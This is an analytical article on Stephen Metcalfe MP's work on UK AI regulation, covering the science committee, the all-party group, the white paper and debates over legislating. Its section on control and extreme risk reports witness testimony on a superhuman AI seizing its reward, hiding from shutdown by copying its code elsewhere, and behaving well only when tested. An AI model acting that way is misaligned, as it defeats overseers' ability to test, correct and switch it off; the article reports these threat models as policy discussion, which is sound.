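# Stephen Metcalfe on the regulation of artificial intelligence in the United Kingdom

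## Metcalfe's roles in Parliament and the British plan for regulating AI

Stephen Metcalfe is a British Conservative politician who was MP for South Basildon and East Thurrock, in Essex, from May 2010 until he lost his seat at the general election of July 2024. He was never the minister responsible for artificial intelligence. He worked on it through two bodies that can examine policy but cannot make it: the Commons science committee, which he chaired for a little over six months, and the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI), which he helped to found and led until he left Parliament. During those years the British government decided to leave AI to existing regulators and put off a general AI law. That decision is the background to much of what Metcalfe said about AI from 2022 onwards.

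### The science committee and the all-party group

A select committee is a small cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises one government department. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (2023), known until that year as the Science and Technology Committee, examines the spending, administration and policy of the department of the same name, and checks that decisions across government are based on sound scientific evidence. It can summon witnesses, question ministers in public and publish recommendations, to which the government replies by convention. It cannot amend the law, and ministers can reject its recommendations.

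Metcalfe joined this committee two months after he entered Parliament. TheyWorkForYou's *Stephen Metcalfe*, a profile on a website that follows MPs' work, lists him as a member from July 2010 to March 2015, from September 2017 to November 2019, and from 25 October 2022. He held the chair from 19 October 2016 to 3 May 2017, the day Parliament dissolved for an early election. He wrote two of his articles on AI, from 2020 and September 2022, during the three-year gap before October 2022, when he belonged to the all-party group but not the committee.

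He returned just in time for the committee's main work on AI, an inquiry into how the country should govern it. At the first public hearing, on 25 January 2023, the chair asked members to declare any relevant interests. The Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) shows that only Metcalfe had one to declare, as co-chair of the APPG AI. He repeated the declaration at a later hearing of the committee. A constituency notice from Metcalfe describes a visit to the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI in Guildford as part of the inquiry. On 13 December 2023, he was among the MPs who questioned Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State responsible for AI. By then, the numbered questions in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) had reached 822.

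An all-party parliamentary group is a much looser body, set up by MPs and members of the House of Lords who share an interest in a subject such as a country, an industry or a disease. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence APPG*, a page on a site that republishes parliamentary records, notes that such groups have no official status within Parliament. The APPG AI can invite speakers, hold what it calls evidence sessions and publish reports, but it cannot compel witnesses to attend, and ministers do not have to reply to it.

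Metcalfe told the committee's witnesses in January 2023 that he started the group in 2016, prompted by talk of AI replacing people, including his constituents. The group's secretariat dates its launch to January 2017, and the parliamentary register lists it from 29 March 2017. He probably began organising it in 2016, before its formal launch and registration. His co-founder was Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer. On his constituency website, Metcalfe set out modest aims for the group: to explain the term "AI", gather evidence without being too technical, work out how AI would affect citizens and organisations, and only then ask "whether and how it should be regulated".

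The Big Innovation Centre, a London organisation, is the group's secretariat. Companies and institutions pay it to plan the programme, produce the reports and handle relations with outside partners. According to Parallel Parliament, the funders in 2017 were Barclays, Deloitte, PwC, KPMG, the law firm Olswang, BP and Oxford University. In 2020 there were thirteen, including Microsoft and Oracle. By 2024 there were seven: Brunel University, the British Standards Institution, Deloitte, EY, PwC and two law firms. The register shows no direct financial benefit to the group itself, and sponsorship of this kind is ordinary for all-party groups. Such sponsorship does not show that anyone paid for a particular opinion. But several of the funders sell AI products, or advice on adopting AI and complying with rules about it, and the organisation they pay arranges the meetings where parliamentarians hear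 about AI. None of the lists includes a trade union or civil liberties group.

Some of the group's own publicity also overstates its authority. Big Innovation Centre's brochure *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls it the "only permanent, authoritative voice" in Parliament on AI matters, but a select committee has a better claim to authority because it has formal powers.

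### The government's plan, 2022 to 2024

The plan grew out of the national AI strategy of September 2021, in which ministers promised to review how the country governed AI. The first result was a policy paper in July 2022, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*. It gave no fixed legal definition of AI and relied instead on two characteristics. An AI system is adaptive, meaning that it learns from data, so its behaviour is determined not only by what a programmer wrote, and autonomous, meaning that it can act without step-by-step human instruction. Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford and the Science and Technology Committee's first witness, thought this about right, since AI covers so many techniques and uses that he did not expect anyone to arrive at a single definition. But he warned that if rules apply only to autonomous systems, a company might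 escape them by installing "a human dummy rubber-stamping decisions" that the machine has made.

The white paper, a formal statement of proposed policy, followed in March 2023. Donelan presented it with a consultation and, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper* (2023), encouraged responses from across the economy and society. At its centre are five principles, which the business minister Kevin Hollinrake listed for MPs in the House of Commons debate *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market* (2023). With a short gloss on each, they are:

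- safety, security and robustness: a system should work reliably and withstand attack;
- transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out that AI is in use and, to a suitable degree, how it reaches its results;
- fairness: it should not discriminate unlawfully or undermine people's rights;
- accountability and governance: some identifiable person or organisation should answer for it;
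- contestability and redress: people whom a decision harms should have a way to challenge it.

Existing regulators, rather than a new AI regulator, would work out what these meant in their own fields and apply them with the powers they already had. For example, if an employer uses software to sift job applications and it marks women down, the Equality Act 2010 already forbids the discrimination, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission already oversees that law. If the employer has misused applicants' personal data, the Information Commissioner's Office can step in, with fines that Hollinrake put at 4% of global turnover or £17 million. The white paper would give both bodies guidance on what to look for, but no new powers, and it would give the rejected applicant no new rights.

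The argument for regulating AI through sector regulators is that they know their sectors. In the House of Commons debate *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the science committee, gave the example of the medicines regulator, which has supervised clinical trials for years and so is the natural body to judge AI in drug discovery or diagnosis. The weakness is that two regulators may interpret "fairness" differently, or a risk may fall outside every regulator's remit. To address this, the white paper proposed central support functions, which the government would at first provide, to monitor the framework's performance, assess risks that cut across sectors, scan for new ones and help firms test products. Clark backed the idea and wanted the central capacity to be substantial and well funded.

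Mick Whitley, the Labour MP who opened the House of Commons debate on the labour market, objected that the principles would have no statutory force and that "underfunded and overstretched regulators" would have to carry them out. A month later Darren Jones, also Labour, told the House of Commons in *National AI Strategy and UNESCO AI Ethics Framework* (2023) that some regulators had the necessary capacity and expertise but most did not. The technology minister, Paul Scully, replied that it would be wrong to conclude that the government saw no need for legislation, but that for the moment it was building on existing layers of regulation.

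The white paper contained a partial answer to Whitley. After an initial period, and when parliamentary time allowed, the government expected to give regulators a legal duty to have due regard to the principles. A regulator under this duty would have to take the principles into account and be able to show that it had, but could still decide that its other obligations outweighed them. The duty would bind only regulators, so it would affect companies building or using AI only through what the regulators chose to do.

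Ministers published their response to the consultation on 6 February 2024. They kept the five principles and the reliance on existing bodies, asked the main regulators to set out their plans by the end of April, and allocated £10 million to build expertise. They did not introduce the due-regard duty but said they would keep it under review. The APPG AI held a session on the response with Saqib Bhatti, the minister for technology and the digital economy. Metcalfe, who had welcomed the 2022 paper because it showed reluctance to interfere with innovation, was by then in his last months as an MP. The basic design remained after his party left office. In UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer citing the later AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government says that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

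### What he left on the record

Metcalfe led an all-party group on AI for seven years, but he did not speak in the Commons debate on AI on 29 June 2023, his main opportunity to make a speech there on the subject. The debate's sponsor, the Conservative MP Matt Warman, described it as the House's first general debate on AI. Nine MPs made speeches, including Clark and Dawn Butler, who both sat on the science committee with Metcalfe.

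He also did not speak in three smaller debates of the period. The House of Commons debate *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), held on 20 October 2021, had only three speakers, one of them the minister. The debate of 22 May 2023 was an adjournment debate, a short slot at the end of the day that usually involves one backbencher and a minister, so his absence from it means almost nothing. His absence from the labour market debate of 26 April 2023 is more significant, because the debate was about jobs, the worry that he said had led him to start the group, and Justin Madders, one of the group's vice-chairs, spoke in it for Labour.

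Metcalfe's contributions in the Chamber were questions, asked in one week of November 2023. On the 13th he asked Mel Stride, the Work and Pensions Secretary, how he had assessed AI's potential impact on the welfare system. Stride said that his department never replaced a human in judgments about a claim or an appeal. Metcalfe then asked about the merits of AI in preventing fraud and about safety measures. According to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2023), Stride credited machine learning and data analytics with much of a roughly 10% fall in fraud and error over the past year, and said there was always human intervention "when it is appropriate". This was a weaker assurance than his first, but the format did not allow Metcalfe a third question. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2023) records that two days later he asked Bhatti about raising public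 awareness of AI's effects and of content that might not be what it seems. Bhatti pointed to the coverage of the recent AI safety summit. Metcalfe was an MP for fourteen years, so there may be other interventions or written questions, but these exchanges are typical of how he worked.

Commons rules require an oral question to seek information or press for action, and "what assessment has he made" is the stock wording. Metcalfe's question to Stride shows that he thought AI in the benefits system worth a minister's time, but not whether he wanted more or less of it. Committee questions are freer, and an MP may put a critic's case to a witness to hear the reply. The preamble to a question is often better evidence of an MP's views. In January 2023, before asking Osborne and his fellow witness for examples, Metcalfe said that six or seven years after he founded the group "we have not really seen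 any impact" of the kind people had feared, and that AI had augmented the way people worked. This was his own assertion, so it is fair to hold him to it.

Metcalfe signed his articles as an officer of the group, so they may not always express his own views. In *Why we need to get AI right from the start* (2020), he reported that Professor Tim Spector of King's College London had told the APPG AI about impressive results from a Covid symptom-tracking app. The praise may well be his own, but the passage mainly relays what a witness said. He argues in his own voice when he calls in the same article for AI education that reaches every citizen. He also does so in *Parliamentary Tech Champion* (2022), where he writes of being "steadfast in my belief" that Britain will lead in future technologies, although that piece is short, promotional and slightly misquotes the title of the policy paper it praises.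 His position in the group does not show what he thought either, because its officers disagreed. Madders attacked the government's light touch on workplace AI in the April 2023 debate, and Dean Russell, a Conservative who became a vice-chair the following January, said in the same debate that Parliament did not have even "10 or 15 months to legislate on AI".

Committee reports are even weaker evidence of what any one member believed, because members agree the text together. An MP's name on the membership list shows at most that the MP was willing to accept the text.

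By October 2024 the group had a new Commons co-chair, Labour's Allison Gardner, alongside Lord Clement-Jones. The nearest thing to a later statement from Metcalfe is a page on his website, *Driving Science & Technology*, where he recalls creating the group "when I was MP" so that parliamentarians would pay more attention to AI's opportunities and risks. The page also describes his weekly committee work as ongoing, so it may date from the 2024 election campaign, when Parliament had dissolved and no candidate could claim to be an MP. He takes no position there on how Britain should regulate AI.

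## Whether and when to legislate

In September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Metcalfe wrote a short article for Nash Squared, a technology recruitment company. He welcomed the government's July policy paper on AI regulation and its aim of making Britain the best place in the world to start and grow an AI firm. He found it promising that ministers saw the significance of "not interfering too much with innovation". The article lists benefits for individuals, countries and the world economy, but mentions no harms, regulators or safeguards. The phrase "too much" allows for some interference, but he did not say how much he would accept, or over what.

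On 25 January 2023, Metcalfe told the Science and Technology Committee's second panel of witnesses that he did not necessarily expect machines to take over, but that "we obviously need some form of regulation" to make sure they didn't. He asked whether existing regulators had the expertise and capacity for the job, and whether a single department or regulator should be responsible for all of it.

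Manish Patel, who ran the health AI company Jiva.ai, replied that the expertise existed but there were too few people, though minutes earlier he had said that the officials who handle applications don't necessarily have the skills to understand them. Katherine Holden of techUK, a trade association with 1,000 members, preferred several regulators to one, provided that nothing was missed. She wanted someone to map the existing rules and show any overlaps and gaps. Metcalfe concluded that "we need to build expert capacity".

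On 22 February Metcalfe asked witnesses from Microsoft, Google and BT which countries Britain should learn from or avoid. Hugh Milward of Microsoft told the Science and Technology Committee to look to the EU for "a model of how not to do it". Jen Gennai of Google pointed to international standards bodies, and Adrian Joseph of BT to Singapore and some elements of the EU's approach. All three had already praised the British plan, and all worked for companies that a stricter law would bind. Metcalfe had the last question of a session that was running over, and he did not ask Milward what was wrong with the EU's approach.

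Milward also had a British model in mind, the inquiry into fertility treatment and embryo research that the philosopher Mary Warnock led in the 1980s. He argued that its principles had lasted because they did not try to solve specific technological problems. The inquiry is a good example, but it does not support leaving principles without legal force. Parliament turned Warnock's work into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which created a dedicated regulator with the power to license clinics and made some kinds of research a crime.

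Later that morning Metcalfe asked Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist, whether making algorithms more transparent would cost developers their trade secrets. Shadbolt didn't think it would. A developer could describe what a system does without revealing how the company had optimised it, or the system could be required to meet a set of benchmarks. Either approach could serve as the core of a legal duty.

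### The argument of December 2023

The King's Speech lists the bills a government plans for the coming session of Parliament. The speech of 7 November 2023 contained no AI bill. Five weeks later Donelan, the technology secretary, came before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, and Metcalfe told her he was "quite pleased" about the omission because "it is not clear yet what we are trying to legislate". He said people kept calling for a law but had no answer when he asked what should be in it.

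Metcalfe argued that Parliament should not legislate on AI yet, because a law needs a defined target and nobody has defined one. He said only that holding back was correct "at the moment".

Some useful laws may not need the kind of target he was asking for. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, had opened the same session with a proposal that didn't need one, asking how a one-clause bill creating the white paper's due-regard duty would stifle innovation. The bill would bind only the existing regulators, who would have to consider principles that were already published. Nobody would need to define AI or decide which uses of it are dangerous.

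Donelan did not explain how such a bill would do harm. She said that regulators had to follow the law anyway, and that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on only that aspect of AI. Clark pointed out that the government had said it would need to. Donelan replied that the government had not promised in the white paper to do so within that Parliament. Metcalfe spoke about twenty questions later and did not take up Clark's idea.

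He could have argued in his defence that the duty might achieve very little. Sarah Munby, the department's most senior civil servant, told the committee that regulators typically had the legal powers they needed, because British regulation tends to govern outcomes. Data protection law, for example, already requires companies to be fair, but they lack guidance on how to do this when software makes the decision. Munby's view rested on the department's own survey of regulators' powers, however. When Clark asked whether the department would publish it, she said only that there might come a point when it was appropriate to share more, so MPs could not check her claim.

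The claim that nobody had said what a law should do is harder to defend, because three MPs had offered answers that summer, in debates where Metcalfe did not speak. Darren Jones told the House of Commons on 22 May that he, too, wanted flexible rules that kept Britain attractive to technology companies. But he ranked uses of AI by the harm they could do, from restaurant bookings at the bottom, through software that employers impose on workers, to facial recognition that wrongly identifies someone as a criminal. He wanted protections in place before the worst happened, "not in the aftermath of a tragedy or scandal", and thought MPs should find a faster way to make law if the usual one was too slow.

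Dawn Butler's speech of 29 June is more awkward for Metcalfe, because she sat on the same committee and had heard much of the same evidence. She told the House of Commons that she had at first thought it reasonable to extend existing laws, but the evidence had persuaded her that "we need to go a great deal further". She proposed a digital bill of rights that would outlaw the most dangerous uses of AI and ensure people were told when a system was using their face. It would also address the copying of people's voices with AI, for which she said she had learned from the music industry that there was no legal recourse.

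Jo Gideon, a Conservative, cited a case from the Netherlands in the same debate. The Dutch tax authorities had used an AI tool to look for fraud in childcare benefits. It wrongly accused innocent families, some of whom faced financial ruin, and when they challenged the decisions, officials said they could not access the data behind them. Gideon noted that the white paper put no new obligation on British public bodies to disclose their use of AI, meet standards of accuracy or give people a way to contest mistakes. Each of these duties would fall on public bodies and is specific enough that a drafter could start work on it.

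None of the three MPs produced a draft bill, and they did not agree on a purpose for one. Metcalfe was right if he meant that there was no settled proposal, but he was wrong to say that nobody was answering the question at all. He offered a possible answer himself immediately afterwards, when he said that sorting AI tools by level of risk was potentially a good idea.

His caution makes most sense for the most powerful general models, whose abilities nobody yet knows. Donelan argued that no country fully understood their risks, that the next generation would arrive within six months and that a British law takes about a year to pass, so it was better to build a team that could test the models. This argument is much weaker for software that sifts job applications. At the inquiry's first hearing, eleven months earlier, Michael Osborne had already told the committee about an Amazon hiring algorithm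 that preferred men to women with otherwise identical CVs.

Matt Warman, who opened the June debate, argued that most harms from AI are already illegal and that Parliament should look for the loopholes. He compared this with upskirting, the secret photographing of people under their clothes, which MPs made a specific offence after new technology exposed a loophole in the law on voyeurism. Warman's approach is close to Metcalfe's position, but it depends on someone looking for the loopholes.

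### Donelan on the EU's rules

Metcalfe asked Donelan what she thought of the EU's risk levels. She said the EU was "basically categorising sectors based on risk", which she called a blunt tool, and that Britain looked at context instead. She also noted that the full text was not yet out. EU negotiators had reached their political deal only days before.

The Act as passed in 2024 does not fit her description well. Its list of high-risk systems starts from broad areas such as education, policing and employment, but then names particular uses within each. For example, it includes software that filters job applications but not software that only books interviews. A developer can also argue that a listed system performs only a narrow procedural task and so falls outside the strict rules, unless it profiles people. The Act therefore also regulates by context, though lawmakers decide much of the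 context in advance.

Holden had made a better criticism in January 2023, when she said that a static list of high-risk uses would need constant updating. The final Act partly addresses this by letting the European Commission add uses to the list without a new law. Donelan was more accurate about timing. She said the EU's new AI Office would need two to three years to become fully functional, and under the Act's timetable its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began in August 2026.

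Metcalfe also raised with Donelan the worry that, without a law, Britain would give the EU and the US an advantage over the coming year. Donelan said Britain was ahead because it alone had an institute ready to evaluate the next models. She addressed safety testing but not whose rules companies would design their products around, and Metcalfe did not follow up.

### What the science committee recommended

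In its interim report of 31 August 2023, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee broadly supported working through existing regulators. But it said that legislation had to come before Parliament in the next session, because an election was likely in 2024, and that Britain otherwise risked falling behind the EU and the US. It cited GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as a precedent for how difficult it is for a country to do something different once one approach has established itself.

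The next session opened with the King's Speech of November 2023. UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* lists a letter the committee sent to Donelan three days after the speech and the government's formal response to the report, which followed on 16 November.

Metcalfe was a member of the committee throughout, but in December he welcomed the omission that its interim report had warned against. The two positions are incompatible. He may have changed his mind over the autumn, or he may never have agreed with that part of the report. Either way, the report's call for a bill can't be taken as his opinion.

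The final report came out on 28 May 2024, six days after Rishi Sunak called the election. In the accompanying announcement, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee again judged the sector-by-sector approach to be right. Its position on legislation had softened. According to *Governing the ungovernable*, a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the committee now advised ministers to legislate if the current approach appeared insufficient, to learn from other countries' laws and to make clear who is liable when AI does harm. It also told them to publish the survey of regulators' powers that Munby had withheld.

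This is much closer to what Metcalfe had said in December. It also calls for the government to publish its list of gaps, which he did not request when he questioned Donelan and Munby that day. A person who opposes a law because nobody knows what it should cover ought to want that list published.

### The all-party group's meeting with the minister

On 26 February 2024, Metcalfe chaired the APPG AI's session with Saqib Bhatti on the consultation response. The record, the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Feedback on the Government Response to the White Paper Consultation* (2024), is a self-described "creative transcript" with omissions, so its wording is approximate. Bhatti, like Donelan, held that binding measures would come eventually but that introducing them at that point would risk derailing progress.

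Metcalfe's co-chair, Lord Clement-Jones, raised the sharpest objection. He asked how the government could rely on a voluntary system in which regulators set out their intentions but had no real authority to enforce them. Bhatti said that the two might not agree, and repeated that the time was not right to legislate.

Two other guests made more specific proposals to a minister, eleven weeks after Metcalfe, who was chairing the meeting, had complained that nobody would say what to legislate. Zoe Webster, AI director at BT, liked much of the government's plan, but she wanted ministers to make the promises that AI companies had given at the Bletchley Park safety summit mandatory "sooner rather than later", and to require developers and users of AI to report incidents. She said she was shocked by how little suppliers could tell BT about the AI they were trying to sell it. David Leslie of the Alan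 Turing Institute proposed strict transparency and accountability requirements for organisations, which would leave engineers free to experiment.

Metcalfe himself was worried about deception, particularly at elections. He said that people with bad intentions may ignore regulations even where they exist, and asked whether there was a pressing need for "some kind of body to act as a buffer and filter", which would check that information was what it appeared to be. This is a surprising idea from someone wary of interfering, because an official filter on information would be a far bigger step than Clark's one-clause bill and would raise the problem of who decides what is genuine. But he was only asking, and did not say whether the body should have legal powers. Bhatti talked about the responsibilities of social media companies and the need for public education, and neither accepted nor rejected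 the suggestion.

### One hiring tool, two sets of rules

The software that sifts job applications and marks women down is again a useful example. Suppose an employer bought it from another company, it was trained on the employer's past hires, who were mostly men, and it forwards only the top-scoring tenth of applications.

In Britain no regulator has to approve the tool before the employer uses it, but the employer must assess the risks to applicants' personal data. A woman rejected by the tool can bring a claim under the Equality Act, but she first has to suspect that the software treated her unfairly, and she sees only her own rejection. If the software made the decision alone, data protection law gives her the right to information about it, to contest it and to have a person review it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave employers more freedom to automate decisions but kept those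 safeguards, which still apply where human involvement was not meaningful. This partly addresses Osborne's fear that a human will merely rubber-stamp the machine's decision. Most of these duties fall on the employer rather than the company that built the tool.

Under the EU Act the same tool is high-risk, and most of the work comes before anyone uses it. The builder has to examine the training data for bias, manage the risks it finds, document how the system works and design it so that a person can oversee it. The employer has to tell applicants that it is using the system and appoint someone competent to oversee it. A rejected applicant can ask what part the tool played in the decision. The bias against women might still get through, but the builder would have had a legal duty to look for it. The Act also creates paperwork, which is hardest on the small firms that Metcalfe, in his 2022 article,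 hoped would flourish.

Only some of this timetable has gone to plan. Since February 2025 the EU has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work, and the Commission's guidelines also apply the ban to job candidates. The high-risk duties for hiring tools were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, partly because the technical standards that companies would follow were not ready.

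Hiring software was already an identifiable target for regulation when Metcalfe spoke, though he could not see one. The Commission's first draft of the Act, in April 2021, had named the screening of job applications as a high-risk use. But the delay gives his caution some support for a different reason, since the EU said what it wanted to regulate years before it could tell companies how to comply.

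Some British companies also have to follow AI regulations even if Britain holds back from legislating. Holden told the Science and Technology Committee that the EU's rules apply wherever a system's output is used in the EU. A firm in Essex that sells its screening tool to an employer in Dublin therefore has to meet them. It would then have to decide whether to build a second, looser version for British customers.

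### British policy since the 2024 election

Labour came to power in July 2024 with a narrower aim than a general AI law. Its first King's Speech said the government would seek "appropriate legislation" for the developers of the most powerful models, but the list of bills did not include an AI bill. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *1st Special Report* (2025), which was the government's reply to the committee's final report, appeared on 10 January 2025. The AI Opportunities Action Plan followed three days later and was mainly about growth and adoption.

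Labour kept the Conservative design for all but the most powerful models. Metcalfe had said that the obstacle to legislation was uncertainty about what to legislate. Labour named the most powerful models as its target in its first month in government, but by the end of 2025, almost eighteen months later, it had not introduced the promised bill.

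## Control, extreme risk and public trust

Metcalfe opposed an early AI law but wanted people to keep control of the technology. On 25 January 2023, at the first hearing of the science committee's inquiry, he discussed how they might do so with Michael Cohen, a doctoral researcher in engineering science at Oxford who thought a sufficiently advanced AI could kill everyone. Their brief exchange (questions 35 and 36 of the transcript) contains Metcalfe's most direct statement on extreme risk.

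### Cohen's argument

Cohen was worried about superhuman AI, meaning AI that can do almost any task better than people can. He told the Science and Technology Committee that developers train AI for long-term tasks much as people train animals, by rewarding the behaviour they like. A dog that finds the treat cupboard no longer has to obey, and a bear in the woods would probably take the bag of treats by force. Cohen argued that an AI that could seize control of its own reward would likewise do so, because it has been trained to pursue that reward. It would then put all the energy it could get into keeping that control, leaving none for people.

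He did not think this was true of systems that only make predictions or imitate people, and wanted regulators to concentrate on agents that plan far ahead using a learned model of the world. He thought the danger was at least several years away, with a small chance of something like it within five years and some chance that it would take more than sixty. Because nobody knew when it would arrive, he wanted governments to prepare for the early end of that range.

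The dog and the bear are illustrations, and Cohen had no example of an AI behaving like this. His argument also assumes that a trained system will pursue the reward itself, but it might only learn the habits that earned the reward. Still, Michael Osborne, the Oxford professor giving evidence alongside him, had already given the committee a reason to take rewards seriously. He said that a dog in Paris in 1908 received a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, and soon began pushing children in so that it could rescue them.

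### Questions 35 and 36

After Cohen said that regulators were unlikely to succeed by looking inside a black box, Metcalfe agreed that it was very difficult to make such a system explain itself, "because it is a mystery". He suggested repeatability or predictability as another way to check that people were getting what they wanted from an AI. He said there must be some way of controlling AI, since there was nothing artificial or intelligent about it. He then returned to what he called Cohen's "Terminator" plot and asked, "surely we can just pull the plug?"

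Cohen replied that people could certainly switch off today's AI, and wouldn't even need to. But a system much smarter than people in every field would presumably avoid raising any alarm while they could still switch it off. He said that if he were such an AI, he might start by going online and copying his code to a machine that nobody knew about.

Metcalfe did not want to go down "that rabbit hole" because he thought it "an unrealistic scenario". He did not say which step of the argument he found unrealistic, and he asked Cohen to return to repeatability. Cohen said that repeatability was worth looking for in some settings, but that a series of tests would do little to reveal whether an AI would do something truly catastrophic.

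This was the same point as his answer about the plug. If a system has a reason to hide something and can tell when people are testing it, it will behave well however often they repeat the test. Its behaviour may still be strictly repeatable, because the real world gives it a different input from the test.

Osborne spoke next and agreed with everything Cohen had said. When Aaron Bell, another Conservative on the committee, asked him how realistic the bleak scenario was, he said it was realistic. He argued that AI was an attempt to reproduce what had let humans change the face of the earth, so it could be as dangerous to us as we had been to the dodo. He saw every reason to expect that AI at least as capable as people might arrive this century, though he did not think it was imminent. Metcalfe was now disagreeing with both witnesses on the panel, although two researchers from one university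 are not a sample of expert opinion.

### The same worry, four weeks later

On 22 February, Metcalfe put an argument much like Cohen's to Google, Microsoft and BT, who were witnesses before the Science and Technology Committee. He said that science fiction tends to become fact when it does not require completely new discoveries. The companies had spoken of keeping a human in the loop, meaning a person who supervises the system and can step in. Metcalfe objected that "an AI might decide that, actually, we are the problem" and remove people from the loop because they were getting in the way of its task. He asked whether anyone was working to prevent this.

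Jen Gennai of Google said that her company brought in outside experts, including futurists, and tested itself against imagined futures. Later in the session Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative, asked about long-term planning algorithms, the kind of AI that Cohen wanted to regulate. Hugh Milward of Microsoft said he did not know what a long-term planning algorithm was. Gennai was less concerned than Fletcher that an AI could get out of control, because humans choose its objective, build it and monitor it. Osborne's example of the dog is a fair reply to this argument, since humans had chosen the dog's reward too.

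Metcalfe called the worry "my concern", so it was at least partly his own, and he was talking about the next fifty years. He may have thought a takeover unrealistic in the near future but worth guarding against over a lifetime, which would make his remarks at the two hearings consistent. It would also put him closer to Cohen than he sounded in January, because Cohen had not said a takeover would happen soon.

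### What repeatability can show

Repeatability, predictability and explainability are easy to confuse, and Metcalfe conflated the first two. Suppose a bank's lending model rejects people with sound finances because they live in certain postcodes, where many residents belong to ethnic minorities. Someone who applies twice with the same details is refused both times, so the model is repeatable but still unfair. It may also be predictable, because a broker who has seen a thousand of its decisions could guess the next one without knowing the reason for it. It is explainable only if someone can find out that the postcode caused the refusal, and the bank would still have to decide to act on that finding.

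Repeatability is still more useful than Cohen's short answer suggests. An auditor can submit the same application twice, changing only the postcode, and see whether the decision changes. If the model's answers varied at random, the auditor would have to repeat the comparison many times. A repeatable model also lets an ombudsman re-run a disputed decision. But the auditor has to know what to look for. Metcalfe wanted to check that people were getting what they wanted from an AI, which requires someone to set out first what they want, including who should not be disadvantaged.

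Later on the morning of Metcalfe's exchange with Cohen, Manish Patel, the head of a health AI company, told the committee about a company that had analysed an algorithm with excellent results at finding breast cancer in scans. The company found that the algorithm was reading the diagnosis, which was printed in one corner of the scan. Repeating the test on the same scans would have produced the same excellent results. Trying it on scans without the lettering would probably have exposed the fault. Good testing can therefore sometimes reveal a fault without an explanation of how the algorithm works, but only if the testers think of the right test.

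The academics Metcalfe questioned in February were more hopeful about explanations than he had been. Nigel Shadbolt called it "a counsel of despair" to accept that black boxes could not be explained, and said researchers were already working on the problem. He also pointed out that large models are statistical, so some indeterminacy will always remain. A chatbot, for example, usually picks its words partly by chance and can answer the same question differently each time. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, did not want regulation to wait for the research. She proposed auditing systems that nobody can explain by testing and simulating them in various environments, which was close to Metcalfe's own suggestion.

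### Data and human oversight

Metcalfe had for some years been more consistently interested in ordinary failures. In his *New Statesman* article of September 2020, he wrote that the pandemic had exposed the damage that skewed data and mismatched algorithms could do. His main example was online retail, where algorithms trained to predict what customers would buy failed when the pandemic changed what people needed. Experts had to update the systems with new data, which for Metcalfe showed the importance of a "human-in-the-loop".

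The human in this example repairs a system after it has gone wrong. That helps the next customer, but someone refused a loan or a benefit by an algorithm needs a person who can look at the individual decision. Metcalfe recognised that the stakes were higher outside shopping. He wrote that the pandemic had sharpened the question of how far to let algorithms into decisions about people's physical and psychological wellbeing, but he did not answer it.

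Metcalfe could have used a more serious example than online shopping. Three weeks before the article appeared, ministers abandoned a statistical model that had set A-level grades in England partly from each school's past results, and had marked down able pupils at schools with weak records. The public found the model unfair even though it was explainable, since the exams regulator had published the method, and repeatable, since the same data would have produced the same grades again.

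On 1 November 2022 Metcalfe chaired a panel on transparency in AI at the UK Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting on internet policy. His own notice of the event gives no year, but UK IGF's *UK Internet Governance Forum Report 2022* (2022) confirms the date. He told the panel that data was the fuel of a new industrial revolution, and asked whether enough people knew that organisations were collecting their data, and how and why they did it. He said that the misuse of data could create bias, intended or not, and called for greater scrutiny.

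In the notice, Stephen Metcalfe said of AI that "We have to take control of it" to ensure transparency and accountability in how people use it. He meant control over the organisations that deploy AI, which is a different problem from Cohen's. A law can make a bank disclose that it uses a model to decide on loans, but disclosure won't stop a system that has copied itself elsewhere.

His fellow panellists were more specific about what the organisations should do. Bridget Boakye of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, told the UK IGF audience that users alone should not have to work out what happens to their data, and that those who collect it should have to meet standards for its use. Evert Haasdijk of Deloitte wanted organisations to be open about their decisions to automate and about what people can do about mistakes. That last point matters most to the rejected borrower, who can do little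 with an explanation without a way to appeal.

Metcalfe described a wider range of possible outcomes from AI after the science committee visited the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI in spring 2023. The notice of the visit mentions the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and Geoffrey Hinton's recent departure from Google to warn about AI that could surpass human intelligence. Metcalfe said that AI could change society in many ways, "from domination and replacement to enhancement and augmentation", and that people had to ensure it enhanced human life. He did not back the pause or say how likely domination was, but he no longer dismissed it as unrealistic.

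### The week after the Bletchley summit

On 8 November 2023 the renamed Science and Technology Committee questioned two organisers of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative, explained that developers could not predict what their next models would be able to do. Nine companies had therefore voluntarily agreed to let governments test new models for the most extreme risks before release.

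Metcalfe asked whether a model could learn secret knowledge about weapons or cyber-attacks from the government experts testing it, and then pass that knowledge on. Clifford said that ChatGPT did not learn from one session to the next, and that the government's agreements with the companies kept its test questions out of future versions. Neither raised Cohen's objection that a capable enough system might behave differently during the tests.

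Clifford also described a problem with shutting down an AI system that arises even if the system is not scheming. Some developers publish their models in full for anyone to download. Critics of the practice, he said, regard it as irreversible because nobody can recall a dangerous model once it is released. Downloaded copies would keep running even if the developer switched off all its own computers.

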